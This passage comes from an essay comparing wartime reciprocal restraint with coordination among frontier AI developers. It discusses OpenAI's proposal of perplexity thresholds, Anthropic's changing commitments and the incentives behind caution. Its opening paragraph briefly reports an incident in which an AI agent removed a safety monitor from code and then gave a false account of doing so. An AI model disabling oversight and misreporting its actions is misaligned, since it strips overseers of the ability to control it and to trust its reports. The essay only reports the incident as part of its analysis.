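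But agents can interfere with that monitoring. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and then given a false account of it. Armies have a milder form of this problem when soldiers protect their comrades.

A company may also want to slow AI development when its government does not. Altman and Brockman note that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they connect with national security. Two armies can arrange a truce by themselves, but Amodei says that some agreements among companies on the pace of development would be legally difficult without government support. A treaty between the United States and China would bind developers only if each government enforced it at home. The nearest wartime parallel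 is a government that ratifies a treaty and then has to make its soldiers comply.

### Where the line would be

It is harder to define when an AI model has become too capable than to understand a rule against using gas. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a published value of x means that the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of e⁻ˣ.

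| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to pass certain values until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The levels in the table are close together. Moving from a model that solves some open problems to one with further "transformative" abilities would mean raising the typical probability by three or four percentage points. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values.

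The Vanguard USA lists other weaknesses that OpenAI concedes. Developers use different training data and test texts, and models that reason step by step become more capable without any fall in perplexity. A developer could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still gain the abilities it was meant to prevent, much as Germany used gas cylinders to get around the ban on gas projectiles. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. According to Diario TI, Amodei called the measure a step toward a common yardstick, but that is some way from accepting a limit based on it.

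Anthropic's threshold has also changed. The company clarified its definition of automated AI research in April 2026, revised it again in July, and said that the onset of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An imprecise limit may still be useful. The 1929 convention's limit of 20 kilometres on a day's march was somewhat arbitrary, but it let both sides know what to expect, which is the main purpose of a treaty in Morrow's theory. Rules about time may be easier to agree on than rules about capability. A 60-day wait is easy to measure, although the companies would still have to agree on which models are capable enough to require one.

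### When caution pays for itself

Amodei argues that safety can attract employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this the "race to the top". It resembles an army treating prisoners well so that more enemy soldiers surrender.

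Investors may reward caution as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of the waiting period and the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suggests a less flattering benefit, pointing out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader may gain from a rule that makes it harder to catch up, just as a strong navy may gain from a ban on submarines.

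If a company benefits from restraint even when its rival races, it has less need for the rival's promise of restraint, but it also loses influence over the rival. Suppose that a careful company earns 2 per round while its rival races, instead of the 0 in the original game. It would earn only 1 by racing too, so its threat to race is not credible, and the rival can keep racing without fear of retaliation.

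Anthropic's delay in 2026 may have been a sacrifice, good business or both, but only a sacrifice would be strong evidence that a developer will hold back when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's pause that year is more informative because the company says the pause hurt its competitive position, although it also had its own security problems to fix.

### Which wartime findings might carry over

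The finding that noise harms reciprocal restraint is the one most likely to apply to AI, because it follows from how retaliation works and not from anything specific to war. Forgiving some apparent breaches would limit the harm, but forgiveness is riskier when a breach might produce an irreversible lead. In war, many small violations can occur before one side gains a decisive advantage from them. Fewer may be enough in frontier AI development, so faster verification would help developers more than a forgiving strategy.

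The poor record of one-sided commitment supports Anthropic's new policy less than it might seem to. Most of the difference disappeared under Morrow's controls, so the record does not show that a developer makes matters worse by holding back alone.

The recent withdrawals from the landmine ban are a closer parallel to Anthropic's replacement of an unconditional pledge as competition intensified. The governments that withdrew had accepted an unconditional duty when war seemed remote and left when it seemed likely. Both cases suggest that unconditional commitments are fragile when they become hard to keep. However, the states had to give six months' notice, while Anthropic may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. A notice period would make a developer's promise more useful to its rivals because they would have time to respond before it lapsed.

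Morrow's numerical estimates cannot be applied to AI development, because developers have only a few months of comparable behaviour and no binding agreement, so joint commitment cannot be compared with one-sided commitment. His findings on when first violations occur depend on battles and territory, and his findings on democracies depend on voters' fears for captured soldiers. These conditions have no obvious counterpart in a company's decision to train a model.
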